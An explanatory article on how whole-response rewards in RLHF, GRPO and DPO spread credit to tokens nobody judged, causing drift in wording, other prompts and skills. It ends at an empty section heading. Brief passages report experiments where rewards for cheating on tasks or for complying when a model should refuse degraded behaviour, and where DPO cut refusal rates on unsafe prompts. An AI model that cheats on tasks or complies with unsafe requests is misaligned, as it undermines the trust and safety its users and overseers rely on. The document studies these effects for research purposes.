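# How whole-response rewards change language model behaviour that nobody judged

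## Whole-response rewards and the tokens they are not about

Developers train language models partly by scoring their responses. A person compares two responses, a second model rates one, or a program checks the final result. This usually produces one number for the whole response, called a whole-response reward. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward applies to everything in the response, including words that played no part in the judgement, so training can also change a model's wording, tone or skills in ways nobody intended.

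To see why, it helps to start with how these models produce text. A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes as the basic description of such models:

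$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per token.

Pretraining fits the parameters to a very large body of text. Post-training then changes the same parameters, and therefore the probabilities. In Lambert's example, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to write about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

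Post-training usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses, so every token is an example of what to write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the evidence is about the whole response, and the training procedure has to turn it into changes at individual tokens.

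### An answer with one judged sentence

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers: "Hello! The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. I hope this helps." Annotators prefer this to an answer that gives 1899, because 1889 is correct. They have no view on the greeting or the closing phrase.

The factual sentence is the judged span, the part of the response that the judgement was about. All other tokens are unjudged. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token (real tokenizers cut text a little differently), the answer has two tokens in the greeting, seven in the fact and five in the closing, so half of its 14 tokens are unjudged.

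This pattern is common. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, observe that raters typically judge sentences or other units of meaning, as when they decide whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. But Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that some questions, such as whether an answer was helpful, often concern the whole response. In that case, every token in the response is judged.

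Annotators can record the span if asked. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each one, then gave reasons that applied to the whole response. They decided how much text to highlight, and were advised to imagine directing someone's attention to the passage. The boundaries of even a recorded span are therefore imprecise, and one annotator might mark the Eiffel Tower sentence where another marks only "1889".

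Most preference data carries less information than this. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating training on human feedback, had annotators consider whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate, and then make a single overall choice. They could mark a response as better or only slightly better. About 18% of the preferences were "slightly better", and the researchers merged these with the rest for training. Some pairs differed only in punctuation or by a very small edit, so a misplaced comma could produce the same label as a wrong date.

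### From the comparison to a reward model

A reward model is a model that predicts such choices by giving each response a number. Developers commonly build one from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the internal state at the last token into a single score, $r(x,y)$. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

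$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. If $y_c$ scores 2 points higher than $y_r$, the probability $P$ that annotators prefer $y_c$ is about 0.88. Training minimizes $-\log P$ over the collected pairs, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores.

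The loss has no term for where the two responses differ. Even if annotators preferred the 1889 answer for its date, the reward model receives only two complete texts and one label. With enough varied pairs it will probably learn to attend to dates, but the label does not require it to. Whatever it learns, it still outputs one number for all 14 tokens.

### Where one number multiplies every token

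Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model produces a group of $G$ responses, each response $y_i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and training maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t u_{i,t}\Big],\qquad u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

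Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its token at position $t$. The other parts are as follows.

- $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better response $i$ scored than its group. Its sign determines whether training pushes the response up or down.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that produced the response. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in one round.
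- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a penalty on distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Its strength is $\beta$.

The advantage $A_i$ depends on the response but not on the position $t$, so every token in the response gets the same value. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a separate reward for each reasoning step, but a single final reward is the standard case.

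Suppose a model gives four answers to the Eiffel Tower question, two with the right date and two with the wrong one, and a check scores them 1 or 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. In a right answer, "1889" gets +1, and so do "Hello" and each word of "I hope this helps". In a wrong answer that ends the same way, the closing words get −1. Whether these pushes cancel or accumulate over a training run depends on, among other things, how often the phrase appears in right answers. Tokens with the same advantage can also change by different amounts, because a token that was already almost certain can't become much more likely.

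Jang derives the same result without the machinery of GRPO. When a single reward $R(y)$ arrives at the end, the basic policy-gradient estimate is

$$R(y)\,(g_1+g_2+\cdots+g_T)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Treating the response as one action or as $T$ separate actions leads to this same expression, because each token is followed by the same final reward. Subtracting a baseline turns the reward into an advantage, which still goes to every token.

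*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a method close to the Eiffel Tower case. It applies GRPO to a reward for factual answers. The advantage is simpler, the reward minus the group mean, but it is still computed for the whole response.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses by minimizing

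$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The term $s(y)$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$, and is negative if training has lowered it. The loss falls when the trained model $\pi_\theta$, relative to the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, shifts probability towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. For each pair, a single weight in the gradient multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$. This weight is between 0 and 1 before the factor $\beta$, and is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. Since each log-probability is a sum over tokens, the same weight again multiplies every token's gradient, with a plus sign in the chosen response and a minus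 sign in the rejected one.

An identical opening is a small exception. If both responses begin with "Hello!", the greeting's two contributions cancel exactly, because the same tokens follow the same prompt. Identical closing phrases might not cancel, because one follows 1889 and the other follows 1899.

Automatic checks can be even narrower than annotators. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool call (a structured request from a model to another program) in which all the arguments are right but a required formatting tag is missing. The penalty for the missing tag applies equally to the correct arguments. In another example, a database query has one wrong column, but the credit for correct formatting and for running without an error outweighs the penalty for the wrong result, so the whole query, including the wrong column, receives positive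 credit. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when models answer questions about images, a rewarded response may contain generic templates and formatting phrases, which a uniform advantage reinforces along with the answer.

### Three places where drift appears

Collateral drift is a change in behaviour that the reward was not meant to cause, on unjudged tokens or unrelated prompts. It can appear in three places, and each needs its own test.

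A whole-response reward can change parts of a response that nobody judged. For example, after training on factual questions, a model may add "I hope this helps" to nine answers in ten, up from five. Counting the correct dates in its answers would not reveal this change.

It can also appear on prompts unrelated to the training. The same model might start ending poems or draft contracts with the phrase. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a less trivial case, in models that had first been through character training, which teaches traits described in a written constitution. Later reinforcement learning often eroded a pro-America preference that character training had instilled, even when the later reward did not oppose the constitution, and even when adherence to the constitution still earned reward. A trained preference about cheese mostly survived the same reinforcement learning, so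 one intact preference is weak evidence that the others are intact.

Finally, drift can affect skills, which developers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known scoring. In the same experiments, accuracy dipped slightly on IFBench, a test of instruction following, after training that rewarded compliance where the model should have refused. It also dipped slightly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after training that rewarded cheating on tasks. Those rewards were deliberately bad, but ordinary RLHF has also lowered benchmark scores. Lambert notes that OpenAI added pretraining text to the training objective for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to repair regressions on public language benchmarks. Such a loss is usually called the alignment tax.

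### KL divergence as a measure of change

All three kinds of drift are changes in probability distributions, and the most common measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{z} P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The value is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $P$ puts substantial probability on outcomes that $Q$ makes very unlikely. In post-training, $P$ is usually the trained model and $Q$ the reference model.

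Suppose that after the Eiffel Tower sentence the reference model adds the closing phrase with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops, while the trained model adds it with probability 0.9. The divergence for this choice is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Now suppose that training raised the probability of "1889" from 0.9 to 0.98, with "1899" as the only alternative. The divergence for that choice is about 0.05. By this measure, training changed the choice of whether to add the closing phrase, which nobody judged, about seven times as much as the choice of date.

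For a complete response, the divergences at the individual positions add up:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The average is taken over responses that the trained model produces. It combines the changes to the date and the closing phrase in one figure, and doesn't show which of the two anybody wanted. It also describes only the prompts used to compute it.

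### When a change outside the judged span is legitimate

A change on an unjudged token can be useful, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. An opening can therefore affect the fact that follows. "Hello!" probably has little effect on the date the model gives, but "Many people get this wrong, but" might make the right date much more or less likely. If it makes the right date more likely, reinforcing that opening helps the model answer correctly.

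Jang also considers the case in which each token could have its own reward. A token should then receive credit only for rewards from its own position onwards, because it can't have influenced what came earlier. If the reward for the date arrived at the end of the factual sentence, the greeting could still receive some credit for it, but the closing phrase could not. A change in the closing phrase is therefore a clearer example of collateral drift than a change in the greeting.

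Written reasoning is the extreme case. Many models work through a mathematics problem before they state the result, and the automatic check may cover only the result. All of the working is then unjudged by the definition above, even though the trainer may have hoped to change it.

Change on other prompts may be welcome too. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two English-language mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, but scores on two Chinese-language mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets with absolute directions such as north and east. Reinforcement learning on that task also raised its per-step accuracy with relative directions, left and right, from 80.8% to 91.8%, although the reward had never covered them.

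## How the reward reaches tokens nobody judged

A shared advantage alone doesn't make unjudged wording drift. When a right answer to the Eiffel Tower question ends with "I hope this helps", its advantage of +1 makes the phrase more likely, but other right answers stop after the date, and the same +1 makes stopping there more likely. These effects cancel on average if the phrase doesn't affect the reward and the model being trained generated the answers. The main candidates for the cause of lasting drift are therefore sampling noise, a correlation between wording and reward, parameters that many tokens share, and training on fixed pairs of responses.

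### Why the average push can be zero

Take one position in a response and hold the prompt and all earlier tokens fixed. Call this context $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward if the model writes token $a$ there and then continues as usual. In on-policy training, where the current model has just produced the responses, the model picks $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The expected contribution of this position to the policy gradient is then

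$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Now suppose that every choice leads to the same expected reward, so that $Q(s,a)=c$. Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, the sum becomes

$$c\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes $c$ and leaves the zero in place.

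For example, suppose the model adds the closing phrase to nine in ten answers that give the right date, and every answer with the right date gets an advantage of +1. The gradient acts on the phrase's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Each answer with the phrase pushes the logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and each answer without it pushes the logit down by 0.9. Over ten answers, nine pushes of +0.1 and one of −0.9 cancel out.

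This zero covers only the position's own contribution, and gradients from other positions can still change the choice made here. The zero also depends on every choice carrying the same weight, but the weights differ slightly because the GRPO formula given earlier divides by the length of each response. A right answer has 9 tokens if it stops after the date and 14 if it adds the closing phrase, so the choice to stop gets a weight of 1/9 and the choice to continue gets 1/14. This favours stopping after a right date and continuing after a wrong one, where the advantage is negative. Some later versions of GRPO largely remove this bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

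### Sampling noise

Even when the expected push on the closing phrase is zero, a single update can push it up or down because it uses only a few samples. Suppose four answers have advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the model is equally likely to add the phrase whether the date is right or wrong. The net push on the phrase is the sum of the advantages of the answers that contain it. If it appears in both right answers and one wrong one, the net push is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. If it appears in one right and one wrong answer, the net push is 0.

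If the model uses the phrase half the time, independently of the reward, the mean push is 0. Each of the four answers contributes a variance of ½ × ½ = ¼, so the total variance and the standard deviation are both 1. On average, the push is 0 in only three groups out of eight, and it is +2 or −2 in one group out of eight.

Over 100 independent groups, the standard deviation of the total push grows to 10, although the average push per group shrinks towards zero. If chance moves the phrase's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward does not pull it back, because the expected push at 0.6 is also zero. The random steps also become smaller near the extremes (at a probability of 0.9, the standard deviation of each step is 0.6), so a habit acquired by chance can last for a long time. Larger batches reduce the noise, and a penalty on distance from the reference model can pull the probability back.

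Preference rewards probably make this worse. Chen and colleagues argue that spreading one preference score over many tokens produces high-variance gradients. The score is also noisy because people disagree and reward models make mistakes. Longer responses contain more unjudged choices that this noise can affect.

Trainers can add noise without noticing. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that most training frameworks split a batch of responses at random into smaller batches and update the model after each one. Suppose all four answers, two right and two wrong, contain the closing phrase. In a single update, they would give the phrase a net push of zero. If the two right answers land in one small batch and the two wrong ones in the next, the phrase gets +2 and then −2, and the second update starts from a model that the first has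 already changed.

Performance fell substantially when the researchers deliberately separated right from wrong answers in this way. When they kept all responses to a prompt together and balanced right and wrong answers, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The 7B model's gain was larger partly because its ordinary training run collapsed. These results measure accuracy, so they don't directly show how much less the wording drifted.

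### Correlation with the reward

Small systematic pushes eventually outgrow noise. A push that averages +0.2 per group adds up to 20 over 100 groups, twice the standard deviation of the noise in the example above. Cheng and colleagues give a compact expression for the part of an update that survives within one group:

$$S=\sum_i A_i\,m_i=\sum_i A_i\,(m_i-\bar m)$$

Here $m_i$ measures how strongly the gradient from response $i$ points in some direction, such as towards the closing phrase, and $\bar m$ is the group's average. The second form follows because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so $S$ is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and the feature. If the phrase appears in the first three of the four answers, setting $m_i$ to 1 where it is present and 0 where it is absent gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 = +1, as before. If it appears in all four, $S$ is zero, so the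 update filters out whatever good and bad responses have in common.

The filter cannot distinguish a feature that deserves reward from an incidental one. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for the right date and another 0.1 for a polite closing because of a quirk in its training data. While the model still gets many dates wrong, the date largely determines the advantages. Once all four answers have the right date, their rewards might be 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The closing phrase now gets a net push of +2, as strong as any the date received. A check that gives only 1 or 0 would score these four answers equally and produce no update. Normalization can therefore turn a slight preference in a learned reward into a strong training signal once the responses no longer differ in the intended skill.

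A phrase can occur more often in high-scoring responses without the reward reinforcing it, so a raw count of phrases can mislead a search for such features. Suppose the model adds the closing phrase after 80% of right dates and 20% of wrong ones, and the reward depends only on the date. Counting phrases in two right and two wrong answers gives an apparent average push of 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = +1.2, but the actual gradient averages zero. After a right date, 80% of answers push the phrase's logit up by 0.2 and 20% push it down by 0.8, which cancels out. The same cancellation happens after a wrong date.

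The phrase would still become more common overall. If training raised the share of right dates from half to all, the phrase would go from 50% of answers to 80%, because the model would more often give a right date, after which it already tended to use the phrase. A trainer can separate this effect from a changed habit by comparing how often the phrase follows a right date before and after training.

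### Shared parameters

The same parameters produce every token, so an update for one token also changes others. Cheng and colleagues work out the size of this effect for a single small step. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$, $\eta$ the step size and $N$ the number of tokens in the batch. To first order,

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\|g_j\|^2+\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big)$$

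The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage. The second adds the advantages of all other tokens, each multiplied by the inner product $\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$, which the researchers call the coupling kernel. If two tokens' gradients point the same way, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other.

Computing this kernel for a whole network is expensive, so they approximate it with the gradient of the last layer:

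$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\approx\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,\langle r_j,r_k\rangle$$

The vector $h_j$ is the model's internal state just before it writes token $j$. The vector $r_j$ is the prediction error. Its entry for each token in the vocabulary is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 otherwise, minus the probability the model gave it. For two occurrences of the same token, the error term is $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities the model gave that token at each position. The term is 0.25 if both probabilities were 0.5, and 0.0001 if both were 0.99. For different tokens it is usually close to zero. Coupling is therefore strong mainly between occurrences of the same token where the model was unsure of it and had similar internal states.

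A pet phrase such as "I hope this helps" fits this description fairly well. The model could equally well have stopped before the "I", and that point looks much the same in a right answer as in a wrong one. Once the phrase has begun, its later words are nearly certain, so they couple weakly.

### Cancellation in mathematics training

Cheng and colleagues tested this account on three Qwen models. They trained the models with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight responses per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0, and no KL penalty, and recorded every token's log-probability immediately before and after an update. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage, becoming less likely in right answers or more likely in wrong ones. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in right and wrong answers, and the changes were similar in size. The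 pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on right answers, which suggests that it comes from interactions between right and wrong answers.

They then tested the coupling kernel by comparing how a candidate token's probability changed under a normal update and under one that left selected other tokens out of the loss. Random tokens had raised the candidate's probability about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Occurrences of the same word that the model had predicted with low confidence had raised it about 75% of the time. The effect weakened when they relaxed either the same-word or the low-confidence condition. They used plain gradient descent for this test because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign and hides differences in its size. The last-layer approximation correctly predicted the direction of a token's change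 for only about 70% of tokens.

The cancellation hypothesis, based on these results, is that opposing updates cancel for tokens common to right and wrong answers, while tokens more typical of right answers become more likely overall. A single reward per response would then produce some token-level credit assignment, although no part of the training procedure computes it.

Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers compared an update on the right answers alone with an ordinary GRPO update, using the same model and batch for both. The right answers alone mostly boosted template and formatting tokens. Including the wrong answers shifted the boost towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. This result is the more informative of the two about unjudged tokens, because it means the wrong answers prevent much of the drift that the right answers would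 cause on their own.

The other experiment estimated what individual tokens were worth. From the context before a token, the researchers generated 256 continuations with the token forced and 256 without forcing it, and compared the average rewards. Since the unforced continuations sometimes contain the token anyway, they corrected for its probability:

$$\Delta(a\mid s)=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{1-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

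where $V(s)$ is the average reward without forcing. If every choice at a position has a value of zero by this definition, the expected gradient there is zero as well. Tokens that GRPO boosted had higher values on average than tokens it suppressed, whether they came from right or wrong answers. The gap grew with more responses per prompt. It shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the responses in a group were right or nearly all were wrong.

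For mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, this is good evidence that ordinary GRPO changes boilerplate less than the formula suggests. The same may not hold for human preferences, which these experiments did not include. An automatic check of a mathematical result ignores most of the wording, so boilerplate is about equally common in right and wrong answers. A reward model may score some wordings higher than others, and the same filter would then let them through. Preference scores are also graded and noisier, and nobody has yet shown that the tokens they boost are the ones the annotators cared about.

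Cancellation also has a drawback, since right and wrong answers share correct steps as well as boilerplate. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time and measured how much more likely the correct responses became. For some questions they became only slightly more likely, or even less likely, which the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement. The effect was strongest when the wrong responses were nearly right, or gave the right answer in the wrong format. Penalizing every token in such a response also penalizes valid reasoning that the correct responses depend on.

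Training only on correct responses raised their likelihood much more but reduced average benchmark performance by 1.3% for one of the models, so the penalties were also useful. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools. In these models, the penalties do more harm when wrong responses resemble correct ones internally, and when the model had given the wrong responses a low probability.

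Coupling also explains how a change can reach other prompts. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, fine-tuned models on pairs of prompts and responses and found that the answer to question B also became steadily more likely as an answer to question A. This was SFT, without any reward, but the coupling works the same way when an advantage multiplies the gradient. If the model represents the end of a factual answer and the end of a draft contract similarly, an update that changes the probability of "I hope this helps" in the first will also change it in the second.

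### Losses on fixed pairs

DPO doesn't meet the conditions of the zero-gradient result, because it trains on a fixed set of responses rather than samples from the current model. Suppose the current model adds the closing phrase half the time, but 90% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset end with it. The phrase then doesn't predict which response was preferred. The expected push on its logit is still proportional to 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 after a right date in a chosen response, and to −0.4 after a wrong date in a rejected one, because the data contain the phrase more often than the model would write it. Both would be zero with on-policy samples.

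The pushes only partly cancel because the model doesn't represent the two contexts identically. Sampling the pairs from the model before training helps at the first step, but the model then changes while the pairs stay the same.

The loss also leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a model can minimize the DPO loss whatever probabilities it gives to responses missing from the data. Even for responses in the data, the loss constrains only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so both can become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further.

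Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show when this happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\|g_r\|^2\big)$$

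where $C$ is positive and combines the step size with the weight of the pair. Each change depends on the other response's gradient, an effect the researchers call gradient entanglement. Suppose the squared lengths of $g_c$ and $g_r$ are 1 and 4, and their inner product is 1.5. The chosen response then changes by −0.5$C$ and the rejected one by −2.5$C$. The gap widens by 2$C$, as the loss requires, while the chosen response becomes less likely. With a small inner product, the chosen response would rise and the rejected one would fall. With a large inner product and a longer chosen gradient, both can rise.

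Yuan and colleagues also work out where the changes occur when two responses differ in a single token. If two Eiffel Tower answers have the same greeting and closing phrase and differ only in the date, the pushes on the shared opening cancel, as before. In their simplified model, "1889" becomes more likely, but every shared token after it becomes less likely in the chosen answer.

This happens because the model gives the shared ending a slightly higher probability after the right date than after the wrong one, as the proof assumes. If a closing token has a probability of 0.9 after the right date and 0.8 after the wrong one, the chosen answer pushes the token up by 0.1 and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.2. Because the parameters are shared, the larger downward push outweighs the upward one, and training makes the closing phrase less likely even though both answers contain it and nobody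 objected to it.

They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short texts. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen response became more likely. When both continued with the same words, its probability fell, and it fell further with "sentiment based on my judgement" than with "sentiment" alone. The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of some identical words were almost parallel. In the cases with a shared ending, however, the chosen response became less likely even though the measured inner products did not meet the theory's condition for a fall. The researchers suspect that the one-step approximation is too loose.

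In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though the loss improves. This can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but in their experiments it sometimes moved to responses with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

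In their explanation, the model uses a vector to score each token, and the update follows the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two vectors have in common, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

A larger experiment shows that this can weaken safety training. For a set of unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model itself and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of that probability went to compliance. This happened even though the pairs came from the model's own samples.

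Overlap in wording turned out to be a poor predictor of which pairs cause trouble. Razin and colleagues compared edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, with a score based on internal states:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c,y_r)=\Big\langle\sum_k h_{c,k},\ \sum_{k'}h_{r,k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_{c,k}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{c,k}$ and $h_{r,k'}$ are the internal states before each token of the chosen and the rejected response. The CHES score ranked groups of pairs by how far the probability of their chosen responses would fall, while edit distance did not. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (normalized for length) avoided the loss of refusals. Responses with identical wording can therefore have entangled gradients, but so can two differently worded refusals. Human preference data may contain many such pairs, because annotators often have to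 choose between two good answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example in which the chosen response scores 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected one 0.91.

Ren describes a related mechanism, the squeezing effect, in which lowering an unlikely token's probability moves probability to whatever the model already favoured. Suppose that after the date the model stops with probability 0.90, adds "I hope this helps" with probability 0.09, and adds "Cheers" with probability 0.01. A rejected response ends with "Cheers". One gradient step against it, with a step size of 1 and applied directly to the logits, lowers the logit for "Cheers" by 0.99 and raises the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.90 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.042 and 0.002. Only stopping gains probability, and "I hope this helps"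 loses more than half of its probability although the rejected response did not contain it.

The extra push towards the model's most likely token cancels if the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text. This happens only at the first token where the two responses differ, because the preceding text is different from then on.

To see whether real models behave this way, Ren applied DPO to several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probability of many kinds of responses. After long training, nearly all kinds became less likely, including the chosen responses and random text that was never in the data. The lost probability went to sequences made of the model's most likely token at each position. This concentration can make output repetitive, and one degenerate response Ren shows repeats "thank you for using me!" over and over. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in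 Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified model of logits, on the grounds that several effects seen in it also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, which gives on-policy pairs some advantage. Ren tested this by using SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of an ordinary DPO model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

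Removing the negative half of the DPO loss, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, would stop the squeezing but would probably also make the model generalize less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of the loss separately and suggests that the negative half may be part of the reason DPO generalizes better than SFT. Early in training, the negative half limited the changes that the chosen responses were causing.

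## Finding features the reward was not meant to favour

Before training on a reward, a trainer can check whether it favours features that nobody meant to encourage, such as a pet phrase. The trainer compares the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without the feature, which requires no training run.

### How to run the audit

The first step is to choose candidate features. Complaints about an earlier model are a good source. Other good candidates are words and formats that appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or more often in a trained model's output than in its base model's.

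For each prompt, the trainer then samples many responses and subtracts the average reward of those without the feature from the average reward of those with it. The responses should come from the model about to be trained, because RLHF tends to amplify biases that correlate with quality in a model's own samples. Comparing within each prompt keeps a feature from looking favoured just because it is common on easy prompts, where every response scores well. The trainer should also split the results by kind of prompt, because a reward that favours a feature in mathematics and penalizes it in poetry can look neutral on average.

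Even among answers to one prompt, a feature may accompany something that deserves the reward. Suppose the earlier model, which adds the closing phrase after 80% of right dates and 20% of wrong ones, gets half the dates right. If the reward is 1 point for the right date and 0.1 for the phrase, answers with the phrase average 0.9 points and answers without it average 0.2, a gap of 0.7. Among answers with the right date, the gap is only 0.1, which is the reward for the phrase itself.

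A cleaner test is to add the phrase to a response, or delete it, and score both versions. Since deleting a phrase also shortens the response, a third version should replace it with neutral text of the same length. If the trainer has human choices but no reward model yet, a regression that holds length fixed can estimate how much the feature raises the odds that a response is chosen.

If a model's responses with a feature score differently from those without it, that shows only a correlation between the feature and the score. Comparing scores before and after editing a response can show that the edit changes the score. To show that the score then changes the model, researchers have to train it twice, with and without the suspect reward, and few of the studies below did anything similar.

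### OpenAI's goblins

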